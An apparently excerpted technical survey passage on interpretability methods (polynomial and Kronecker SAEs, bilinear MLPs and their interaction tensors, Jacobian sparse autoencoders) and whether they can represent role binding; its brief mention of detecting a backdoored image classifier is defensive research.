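A product term could simply reflect how often two features are active together. To check this, Koromilas and colleagues measured the interaction strength of each pair of latents in GPT-2 Small as the length of the vector λ₂C₂(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ). They counted how often both latents were active at the same token in a million web documents. The correlation between strength and frequency was only 0.06. An ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so they used the covariance of the two activations instead, and its correlation with frequency was 0.82.

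The correlation of 0.06 is good evidence that the weights are not a copy of the co-occurrence counts. The comparison with 0.82 is less informative, because covariance is computed from the activations and tends to grow when two latents are active together more often, whereas the strength measure uses only the decoder's weights. Random weights would also have a correlation near zero, so the low figure doesn't show that the weights capture composition.

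The examples are more convincing. In a passage about beer topped with a shot of espresso, PolySAE's latents for "star" and for "coffee" and "tea" were both active at "Starbucks". The ordinary SAE had a latent there for "Apple" and "Google", which seems to represent well-known companies. That fits Starbucks but leaves out the coffee. In a cubic example, from a news item about Philippine stocks that begins with the site name "Investing.com", PolySAE combined latents for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investment. The ordinary SAE's latent grouped "Investing" with "training" and "running".

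To estimate how common such cases are, Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 70,000 of the 292,361 feature pairs with non-negligible interaction strength. It gave 8,550 of them, or 12%, a score above 0.9 for how well example sentences matched the concept implied by the two features together. But the judge saw sentences in which both features were active, and these might score well just because both topics appear in them. The 12% is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for pairs with weak interactions.

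They also steered GPT-2 Small with 27 pairs of latents. When they used the latents for "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model completed a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions did better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 pairs. However, the steering vector added to the residual stream was only the sum dᵢ + dⱼ of the two latents' linear directions, without the product term. The experiment therefore supports PolySAE's linear directions but does not test whether the interaction directions affect the model's output.

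A product in the decoder describes how latents combine to rebuild one activation vector. The model's later layers may combine the same features differently. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures these downstream effects in ordinary SAEs.

### Exchanging the doctor and the nurse

Suppose a sentence's summary vector activates three latents that are neutral as to role: "doctor" at 2, "treated" at 1 and "nurse" at 3. For "the doctor treated the nurse", the products are:

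- doctor × treated = 2
- treated × nurse = 3
- doctor × nurse = 6
- doctor × treated × nurse = 6

The latents don't depend on role, so they have the same activations for "the nurse treated the doctor" as for "the doctor treated the nurse". Their products, squares and cubes are therefore also the same, and the decoder returns the same vector for both sentences. PolySAE fails the role-swap test here, as a plain sum does.

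No decoder could fix this, since any function of z gives the same output when z is the same. But the symmetry of multiplication adds another limitation. Suppose the activations do carry some information about role, with the agent's latent at 3, the patient's at 2, and the latent for "treated" at 1. Swapping the roles now changes the linear terms, and it changes doctor × treated from 3 to 2. But doctor × nurse, where one might look for the relation between the two people, is still 6, and it is the only pairwise product that doesn't change.

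Giving the decoder separate vectors for "doctor with nurse" and "nurse with doctor" would not help either. The decoder would multiply both by the same number, 6, so only their sum would affect the reconstruction. In PolySAE the two vectors are identical, because uᵢ ∗ uⱼ equals uⱼ ∗ uᵢ.

The outer product xyᵀ distinguishes (x, y) from (y, x) because x and y come from two separate slots, whereas PolySAE multiplies a single code by itself. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a similar difficulty with order in an older scheme that binds binary vectors by adding them modulo 2. Because this addition is also commutative, the scheme has to rearrange the entries of one vector before combining it with the other, to mark which vector came second.

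Koromilas and colleagues call their interactions "binding" and list subject–object–context structures among the patterns in their triples. They mostly mean that several features together narrow down a meaning. For example, one of their cubic terms combines "nuclear", "test" and "radiation" in a headline about the United States testing a missile that could reach North Korea. If the two countries changed places, the product of those three latents could stay the same, because it identifies a nuclear test but not who carried it out.

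Multiplication is useful for this kind of narrowing. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, found that multiplying word vectors did better than adding them on a sentence similarity task. In PolySAE, combining "shooting" with "focus" picks out the photographic sense of "shooting", and combining "genetic" with "mod" gives genetic modification. The order of the features often matters little in such phrases, so a symmetric product is enough.

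A product can represent binding if one of its factors already encodes a role. McCoy and colleagues multiply a vector from a set of fillers by a vector from a separate set of roles. PolySAE could do something similar at the token "nurse" if its encoder had a latent for the patient role that was active there. The product nurse × patient would then differ from nurse × agent. The decoder builds each pair's vector from uᵢ and uⱼ, so it would also produce a vector for a pair that never occurred in training. Only a test on unseen pairings could show whether that vector was correct.

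In a summary vector for the whole sentence, however, separate role latents would not be enough. "Doctor", "nurse", "agent" and "patient" would all be active in both sentences, as would all four products of a person with a role, so nothing would indicate which person had which role. The encoder would need a conjunctive feature such as "doctor as agent", but then the code would already contain the binding before any multiplication. Sparsity can also cause a product to fall to zero when an unrelated feature becomes strong because, as Bolik and colleagues note, a code with a fixed number of active latents must drop one whenever a new one enters.

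### Products in the encoder

Other recent dictionaries multiply before the latents are formed, which gives them access to information that role-neutral latents leave out.

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced KronSAE. Its encoder computes two pools of preliminary latents, called bases and extensions, and combines each base uᵢ with each extension vⱼ from the same group:

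zᵢⱼ = √(uᵢvⱼ) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise

KronSAE combines a base with an extension much like a logical AND. One base in Gemma-2-2B responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual concepts. Combining it with different extensions separated these three meanings. A fourth extension produced a latent for steroids and hormones, which one would not expect from the description of either the base or the extension. On Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, KronSAE could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while reducing explained variance by less than 1%.

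These products, unlike PolySAE's, are ordered, because base i with extension j is a different latent from base j with extension i. In principle, the bases could detect subjects and the extensions objects. "Cats chase dogs" would then activate the latent for (cats, dogs), and "Dogs chase cats" would activate the one for (dogs, cats). But the training objective does not encourage this division. Both pools take the same activation vector as input, and the groups that Kurochkin and colleagues describe reflect correlated activity and shared topics, such as numbers or geography. The decoder also has a separate direction for every pair, so even if the encoder detected a pair that never occurred in training, the direction for that pair would be untrained.

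In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) multiply the coordinates of the activation vector x itself, using an adaptation of the bilinear layers found in some networks. Each latent is a weighted sum of products of two coordinates, zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, and the autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of all such products, instead of x. Its latents therefore represent patterns of co-occurrence between coordinates rather than directions, as in an ordinary SAE.

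Whether such a latent can detect a role swap depends on what the network encodes in x. If x is the plain sum (1, 1) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", the tables are identical. The additive matrix binding in the first section gave the vectors (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). A latent that multiplies the first coordinate by the fourth would be 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second, so it would pass the role-swap test. This works because the first and fourth coordinates already stand for cats as subject and dogs as object. The multiplication itself is still symmetric, and Dooms and colleagues note that only the symmetric part of Wᵢ affects the latent.

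These autoencoders were trained on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. They reconstructed the table better when each latent could combine several squared directions instead of only one, and better still when the number of directions was unlimited. One latent separated uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place, and an earlier version, in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), had a latent for possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". These are grammatical distinctions, but a latent for "her" doesn't identify who owns what. Individual latents also agreed by only 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, although the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. A latent that appears to represent a relation might therefore have no close counterpart in another autoencoder trained on the same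 model.

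## Bilinear layers and their interaction tensors

PolySAE and KronSAE multiply features in a dictionary trained on a finished network's activations. A bilinear layer multiplies inside the network, in place of a transformer's usual MLP. Its weights alone determine how strongly any two inputs interact, so researchers can calculate these strengths without running text through the model. But the strength for a pair of inputs is the same in either order, so the layer can respond to who did what to whom only if its input already distinguishes the roles.

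### Why an ordinary MLP is hard to read

In a ReLU neuron, whether two inputs interact can depend on a third. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), where each input is 0 or 1. When x₃ is 0, switching on x₁ or x₂ adds 1 to the output and switching on both adds 2, so the two don't interact. When x₃ is 1, neither has any effect alone, but together they raise the output from 0 to 1. In a real layer, the interaction can depend on every other active feature, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ alone don't determine how they combine.

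*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) calls layers of this kind fully nonlinear. A ReLU layer outputs m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m(x) has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. We could explain the output if we understood how the input features determine m(x). But the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer and see which neurons are active, so the explanation would be circular.

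A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of the input instead:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A further matrix P maps g(x) to the residual stream. Many current language models use gated linear units (GLUs), which compute (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) with a nonlinear function σ. The bilinear layer differs only in leaving out σ.

Suppose the input is a sum of two features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Multiplying out gives

g(x) = a₁²(Wd₁ ⊙ Vd₁) + a₁a₂(Wd₁ ⊙ Vd₂ + Wd₂ ⊙ Vd₁) + a₂²(Wd₂ ⊙ Vd₂)

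The middle bracket is the interaction between the two features, a fixed vector scaled by their activations. A third feature would add more pairs to the sum without changing this one, so researchers can study pairs one at a time and add up the results. Sharkey also hoped this would help if networks turn out to represent far more features than anyone could list. It might then be enough to understand how a layer builds its output features from a smaller set of inputs.

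### The interaction matrix and its eigenvectors

Let w be one row of W and v the matching row of V. The corresponding entry of g(x) is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ, with the weights in the matrix wvᵀ. Each output entry has its own such matrix, called an interaction matrix. Stacked, these matrices form a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. To study any other output direction u, researchers first include P, then sum the matrices, weighting each by the corresponding entry of u. This gives a single matrix Q, and the layer's output along u is xᵀQx.

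Only the symmetric part of Q affects the output. Like any square matrix, Q is the sum of a symmetric part S = (Q + Qᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its transpose, xᵀAᵀx. But Aᵀ = −A, so xᵀAx equals minus itself and must be zero. For example, q₁₂ and q₂₁ both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output.

Exchanging W and V leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input. So even if the rows of W seem to detect subjects and the rows of V objects, this doesn't show that the layer treats the two sides differently. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this fact, that two bilinear layers with different W and V compute the same function if the symmetric parts of their interaction tensors agree.

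A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which we can take to have length one, and real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The output along u then becomes

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term involves only one eigenvector, with no products between different eigenvectors. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the output.

For the smallest example, let w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The output is x₁x₂. The matrix wvᵀ has a single 1 in the top right corner, so its symmetric part has ½ in both off-diagonal corners and zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Dividing each by √2 gives it length one, so the output is

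½ · (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½ · (x₁ − x₂)²/2

At x = (1, 1), the first term is ½ · 4/2 = 1 and the second is 0, so they sum to 1, the value of x₁x₂. At x = (1, 0), the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs can therefore act like a logical AND, producing an output only when both inputs are present.

Without biases, a bilinear layer can represent only interactions between pairs of features, including a feature paired with itself. Adding biases b and c gives (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), which also contains linear terms and a constant. The same analysis works if we append a coordinate to x that always equals 1.

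### Strokes and digits

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) reported the main early experiments in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each digit, they took the output direction that raises its score and decomposed the matching matrix into eigenvectors. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. A negative eigenvector responded to an upward curve at the top right, which is evidence against a 5.

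The top eigenvectors were also stable between training runs, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg's preceding paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that a classifier with only ten eigenvectors per digit lost less than 1% of its accuracy.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear model on a task with a known answer. The model had to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's photographic negative. They found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. A square suits this task because (e·x)² is large whether x matches the pattern or its opposite.

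This insensitivity to sign also makes eigenvectors harder to interpret. One eigenvector for the digit 1 represented 1s with two slopes, one in its positive entries and the other in its negative entries. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, whereas a network's features may not be. Pearce and colleagues expected this to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, because the eigenvectors may then no longer match meaningful features.

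### Negation in a language model

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The model had about 33 million parameters. They also trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs, so that they could express the tensor in terms of latents instead of raw coordinates. Let dᵢ and dⱼ be the directions of two input latents, and let r be the encoder row of an output latent. The strength of their interaction is

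tᵢⱼ = r · P(Wdᵢ ⊙ Vdⱼ)

If the input SAE reconstructs its input well, the output latent's activation is approximately ReLU(Σ tᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), summed over all i and j. The dictionary has 2,048 latents, so each output latent has about 2.1 million possible input pairs, including each latent paired with itself. But only 30 latents are active at any one token, so at most 465 of these pairs contribute.

The paper's main example is a latent in layer 4 that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions were between input latents for negation and input latents that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind had much effect alone. The latent's interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The mechanism closely resembles the AND in the small example. A sentiment latent alone contributes about equally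 to the positive and negative eigenvector terms, so they cancel, but adding a negation latent makes the positive term much larger. Together, the two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, and 0.76 at large activations.

This interaction is real, since it was found in the weights rather than inferred from words that appear together. But it may not be a relation between a negation and what it negates. If the sentiment latent at "not" is active because of a bad wolf mentioned earlier, the product would be the same as when "bad" is about to be negated. Pearce and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked and did not use it to test the scope of negation.

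They checked more generally how well a few eigenvectors approximate output latents, using this model and two others with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. When a latent was active, the approximation from one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with its activation. With two eigenvectors, most latents had correlations above 0.75. These are good results for so few terms, but a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variance, so a single eigenvector misses much of the computation.

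The figures also depend on the SAE. Training an SAE sixteen times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but only reduced its normalised reconstruction error from 0.17 to 0.15. So two SAEs with almost the same reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, can give very different impressions of how simple the layer is. The tensor doesn't depend on a dataset, but a description of it in terms of SAE latents does.

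### What it costs, and converting existing models

Few developers would adopt bilinear layers if they made models much worse. Pearce and colleagues compared them with two common gated layers, ReGLU and SwiGLU, in a six-layer TinyStories model of about 30 million parameters. ReGLU uses ReLU for σ, and SwiGLU uses a smooth function called Swish. Lower losses are better.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
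|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. But each bilinear step was faster, so with equal training time the difference almost disappeared.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, found a larger gap on images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a bilinear network reached 84.6% accuracy and one using GELU, another smooth function, reached 86.8%. A network using their own activation function reached 86.2%, and its leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But with this nonlinear function, the sum of squares no longer exactly equals the layer's output. On TinyStories, the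 bilinear model's final loss was 1.907 and SwiGLU's was 1.904, so for language models the gain in performance may not be worth the loss of exactness.

Further training can also make an existing model bilinear. Swish computes x · sigmoid(βx), which at β = 0 is the linear function x/2. Pearce and colleagues started from TinyLlama-1.1B, which has SwiGLU layers, and gradually reduced β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then continued for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than for a copy that received the same training with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took 400 million tokens in total, compared with 3 trillion for TinyLlama's original training. However, the converted model may compute its outputs somewhat differently, so what researchers learn from its weights may not apply to the original.

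In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximate an ordinary MLP without modifying it. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, they can calculate the quadratic function that best matches the MLP, then analyse its eigenvectors in the same way. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, quadratic functions explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. This comparison used artificial inputs that imitated the statistics of MNIST images, and the quadratic version needed some additional training to fit them. The result suggests that most of this small classifier's computation combines at most two inputs at a time. Language models' activations are probably further from a normal distribution, so it is unclear how well the approximation would work for them.

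### Stacking layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies the products of the first, so its outputs contain products of four inputs. After L layers, the longest products have 2ᴸ factors. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer digit classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction of the first. This produces a tree, but the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. They did not expect the method alone to be useful for large models.

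Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, developed a more efficient method. They treat the whole stack of layers as one large tensor and find the directions in each layer that matter most to the final output, taking all later layers into account. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they could remove about 70% of a three-layer model's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately did not reveal this structure. Their bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks with one to four layers.

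The decomposition also showed that the first two layers did little multiplying. About 90% of their tensors' size came from products with the constant input, which only pass features on linearly. Most of the combining happened in the last layer, which made this model easier to understand, but the experiment therefore didn't test the method on features built through several rounds of multiplication.

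Transformers also need attention, and researchers can replace its softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. Every step except normalisation is then a polynomial in the inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this to compare whole models by their tensors. They tested an image classifier with a hidden backdoor that made it label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images barely revealed the change, while tensor similarity detected it from the weights. They also tracked the training of a two-layer attention model on a large text collection. They acknowledge that they showed the method can detect changes more thoroughly than they showed which components cause them.

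The largest models in this line of work are in Riggs (2026), *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, combining bilinear or SwiGLU layers with bilinear or softmax attention. Switching to bilinear layers made almost no difference. The fully polynomial version, with bilinear layers and bilinear attention, needed about 4% more batches to reach the same loss, and bilinear attention added about 10% to the parameter count. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. Smaller versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax models of that size.

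Such models can perform well at half a billion parameters, but researchers have not yet explained one of that size from its weights. The largest models with published decompositions had 335 million parameters, and Pearce and colleagues examined one layer at a time. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the eigendecomposition to the convolutional layers of networks trained by reinforcement learning. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists only three substantive works on tensors and interpretability, including the work on bilinear MLPs.

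### Where the order comes from

The symmetry of the tensor doesn't prevent a bilinear layer from distinguishing "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". In the first section's example of additive matrix binding, four coordinates stand for cats as subject, dogs as subject, cats as object and dogs as object. The two sentences are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Now suppose a bilinear layer has two hidden units. One multiplies the first coordinate by the fourth, and the other multiplies the second by the third. If P subtracts the second from the first, the output is

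x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

This is 1 when cats chase dogs and −1 when dogs chase cats. The interaction matrix is symmetric, with entries of ½ linking the first and fourth coordinates and −½ linking the second and third. The layer can distinguish the two cases because "cats as subject" and "cats as object" are represented by different directions.

In a less artificial example from physics, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear networks to predict how an object's orientation changes as it rotates, in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. The underlying rule multiplies the orientation q by the angular velocity ω, and the order matters. One part of the result, q₁ω₂ − q₂ω₁, has the same form as the cats and dogs example and changes sign if q and ω exchange values. A symmetric tensor can represent this term as long as q and ω enter the layer through separate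 coordinates.

A bilinear layer could also handle pairs that never occurred together in training. Suppose all subjects are in one part of the space and all objects in another, and in both parts a shared direction marks large animals. If w detects a large subject and v a large object, their product responds to any two large animals, including a bear and a moose, even if no training sentence combined them. But if the network stored "bear as subject" in a direction unrelated to other subjects, w would need to learn it separately. The interaction tensor can show which of these the layer relies on if researchers already know the directions for each animal in each role. Pearce and colleagues did not test role swaps or unseen pairs, so their experiments don't show how often real bilinear models work in either way.

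When a vector summarises several clauses, marking each noun's role doesn't show which subject goes with which object. "Cats chase dogs and dogs chase cats" and "cats chase cats and dogs chase dogs" both add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The product x₁x₄, which detects a cat as subject and a dog as object anywhere in the sentence, is therefore 1 for both, although cats chase dogs only in the first. To separate these sentences, the network would have to mark the clause as well as the role, or keep the two clauses in different token vectors.

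## Training dictionaries for sparse Jacobians

The weights of a bilinear layer give the strength of every interaction, but few language models have such layers. For an ordinary MLP, researchers can instead measure how much each output feature changes when one input feature changes slightly. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for which most of the slopes are close to zero, so that only a few input features have much effect on each output feature. The slopes don't show whether those input features act separately or only together.

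### Two dictionaries and the function between them

When one SAE describes an MLP's input and another its output, both codes are sparse, but each active output latent may still depend a little on every active input latent. Farnik and colleagues compare the problem to reading computer code, where a function with five arguments is much easier to understand than one with 32,000.

A Jacobian SAE is a pair of SAEs that learn together to avoid this problem. Each encoder keeps the k largest entries of its code and sets the rest to zero. Let s be the code for the MLP's input x, and t the code for its output y. Decoding s, running the MLP and encoding the result gives a function from s to t. Its Jacobian has one entry for each pair of latents:

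Jᵢⱼ = ∂tᵢ / ∂sⱼ

This is the slope of output latent i in input latent j, with the other input latents held fixed. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.4, raising sⱼ by 0.1 raises tᵢ by about 0.04. Training minimises

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²)(|J₁₁| + |J₁₂| + …)

where MSE is the mean squared error of each reconstruction. The last term is λ times the average absolute slope between active latents. With λ = 0, training produces two ordinary SAEs.

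In an early version, the MLP received the first SAE's reconstruction x̂. Every change to that SAE also changed the second SAE's training data, which made training unstable. The final version runs the MLP on its real input x.

### Why a token has at most k² slopes

With about 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has roughly a billion entries for every token. A batch of 1,000 tokens would have roughly a trillion, far too many to compute at each training step.

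However, almost all of these entries are zero. An inactive output latent stays at zero when the input changes slightly, so its slopes are zero. Farnik and colleagues made the slopes for inactive input latents zero too, by adding a step at the start of the function that selects the k largest entries of s again. This step leaves s unchanged, but if an inactive latent rises slightly above zero, it sets that latent back to zero. Only slopes between the k active input latents and the k active output latents can be nonzero. With k = 32, that is at most 1,024 per token.

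The zeros for inactive input latents are therefore partly a convention. A latent for "nurse" might still have an effect if the text mentioned a nurse.

Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for the remaining slopes, which is faster than general-purpose software for derivatives. Let W₁ and W₂ be the MLP's two matrices, φ its nonlinear function, and z the vector that enters φ. If dⱼ is the direction of input latent j and eᵢ is the encoder row of output latent i, then

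Jᵢⱼ = eᵢ · W₂(φ′(z) ⊙ W₁dⱼ)

Read from right to left, the expression traces the effect of a small change along dⱼ through the layer. W₁ maps it to changes at the hidden neurons, φ′(z) scales each of these by the neuron's current slope, W₂ maps the result to the output, and eᵢ gives the change in output latent i. Three matrix multiplications give the slopes for all active pairs at once.

The penalty adds little to training time. On Pythia-70m, the smallest Pythia language model in these experiments, a Jacobian pair of SAEs took 72 minutes to train, while a single ordinary SAE took 33.

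### How sparse the slopes became

Slopes between active latents are rarely exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. Jacobian SAEs had far fewer slopes above these thresholds than ordinary SAEs. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, half of the latent pairs with non-zero slopes had an average absolute slope below 0.0007, while the largest slopes in the published examples reached about 0.4.

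A penalty on absolute values could also shrink every slope equally, which would reduce these counts without making the Jacobian sparser. To check this, the team compared several norms of the Jacobian, some of which depend mainly on its largest entries. Uniform shrinking would lower all the norms by about the same proportion. The slopes did shrink slightly, but most of the change came from increased sparsity.

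For Pythia-410m, a λ of about 0.5 gave much sparser slopes, and replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. In automated tests, the latents were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. Above λ = 1, quality fell, almost entirely in the output SAE. Reconstruction was also generally worse in the middle layers, so each layer may need its own λ.

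One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410m links two latents that both respond to "didn", "couldn" and similar tokens just before "'t". The two latents seem to represent the same thing, so here the MLP is probably reinforcing a feature rather than combining several. On a small sample from Pythia-70m, the slopes had correlations of only about 0.1 with the activations of the latents they connect, so a large slope doesn't just indicate that both latents are strongly active. But Farnik and colleagues found the pairs difficult to interpret properly and left a systematic study for later.

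Trained transformers had fewer large slopes than copies with weights reset to random values, and the Jacobian penalty reduced the number of large slopes by a larger proportion in the trained models. This suggests that the method detects structure that models acquire in training.

However, a commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a post that summarises the work, pointed out that scale could confound this comparison. If training only divided an MLP's output by ten, every slope would be a tenth as large and fewer would exceed 0.01, but the computation would be no sparser. Stretching the activations along one feature's direction would also change that feature's slopes. The post's author agreed that sparsity is hard to measure and that more data on the random models would help. The comparison of norms doesn't settle whether scale is a confounder here, because it was between the two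 kinds of SAE, not between trained and random transformers.

### A linearity test that products can pass

A slope describes only the effect of a small change. To test whether slopes also predict the effects of large changes, Farnik and colleagues varied one input latent at a time, kept the others fixed, and plotted the response of one output latent. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to some point and then jumped to a sloping line, and 2% had other shapes. In a larger test on Pythia-410m, they lowered input latents by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. The slope predicted the size of the response almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

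The team concluded that the function between the codes is mostly linear. But these tests can't detect products of different latents. The product ab is linear in either latent when the other is fixed, so a layer that only multiplied pairs of different latents would pass perfectly.

For example, let a be the activation of "doctor as agent" and b the activation of "nurse as patient". One output latent computes f = ab, so it is active only when both are present. Another computes g = 2a + b − 2, which adds their separate effects. At a = 1 and b = 2, both outputs are 2. The derivative of f is b with respect to a and a with respect to b, so its Jacobian at this point is (2, 1), the same as that of g.

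| Change from (1, 2) | Prediction from slopes | f = ab | g = 2a + b − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a by 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Raise b by 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise both by 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The two functions differ only when both inputs change. The extra 1 in f is the interaction, and it equals the second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b. For g, this derivative is zero. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) applies the same distinction to groups of latents. If the groups affect an output only additively, every second derivative with respect to latents from two different groups is zero.

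A sparse Jacobian narrows the search for interactions. If an output latent has large slopes with respect to only four input latents, there are six pairs to check, compared with 496 if it has large slopes with respect to all 32 active latents. But the slopes don't show which of the six pairs, if any, interact.

Slopes from many tokens contain more information. At a = 1 and b = 1, the Jacobian of f is (1, 1), while that of g is still (2, 1). An interaction therefore appears as a slope that depends on another latent. In the formula for Jᵢⱼ, this dependence comes from φ′(z), because every active input latent contributes to z.

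The published statistics suggest that such dependence is common. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the median across pairs of latents was about 0.0007 for the average absolute slope and about 0.0003 for the slope's standard deviation across tokens. If most curves are straight when only one latent varies, most of this variation must come from the rest of the input. The comparison is rough because half of the pairs had non-zero slopes at six tokens or fewer. It also doesn't identify which latents interact.

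Slopes can also completely miss an interaction between two inputs. At a = 0 and b = 0, both slopes of ab are zero, although raising both inputs changes the output. More generally, *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proves that neither gradients nor changes to single components can identify a pure interaction. How much this matters in practice depends on the behaviour. When GPT-2 small chose between names in prompts like Munigety's, predicting the effects of new interventions required an interaction between two groups of attention heads. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98.3% of the variation in responses, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it.

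*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* proposes measuring this directly. Researchers keep different subsets of SAE latents, record the model's behaviour, and calculate how much of the variation the best additive model leaves unexplained. They then check how much of the remainder can be explained by pairs of latents. Applying this method to the short lists from a Jacobian SAE would separate cases like f from cases like g.

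### Latents that switch on or off

The slopes also apply only while the same latents remain active. A change to the input can push one latent out of the k largest and let another in, which can produce the jumps in the curves. The Jacobian gives the new latent a slope of zero because it was inactive before, even though its activation may now be well above zero.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that setting one latent to zero in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the next layer's code. For one pair of layers, predictions from slopes had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Using the same slopes to work out which latents would be in the new top k reduced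 the error to 0.121.

These results are compatible with the 97.7% that Farnik and colleagues found, because their figure concerns individual pairs, and a few jumps among 1,024 pairs can account for most of the change in the whole code. Li studied whole transformer blocks and did not use Jacobian SAEs, so the error might be smaller across a single MLP. For SAEs that keep every positive latent instead of the top k, the error from slopes was only 0.075, so the top-k rule seems to cause most of the error.

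The jumps may also affect the language model less than they affect the code. Li put the predicted codes back into the model and tested whether it would choose a verb form that agreed with the subject. The more accurate codes predicted the model's response with an average error of 0.285 logits, which was worse than codes that ignored the switching (0.146) and worse than predicting no change (0.237). Some of the switching therefore probably reflects how the dictionary divides up an activation rather than how the model uses it.

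### Later work on sparse connections

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse Jacobian lets researchers remove connections. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, kept only the strongest, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They repeated this with different numbers of connections to score how few were enough.

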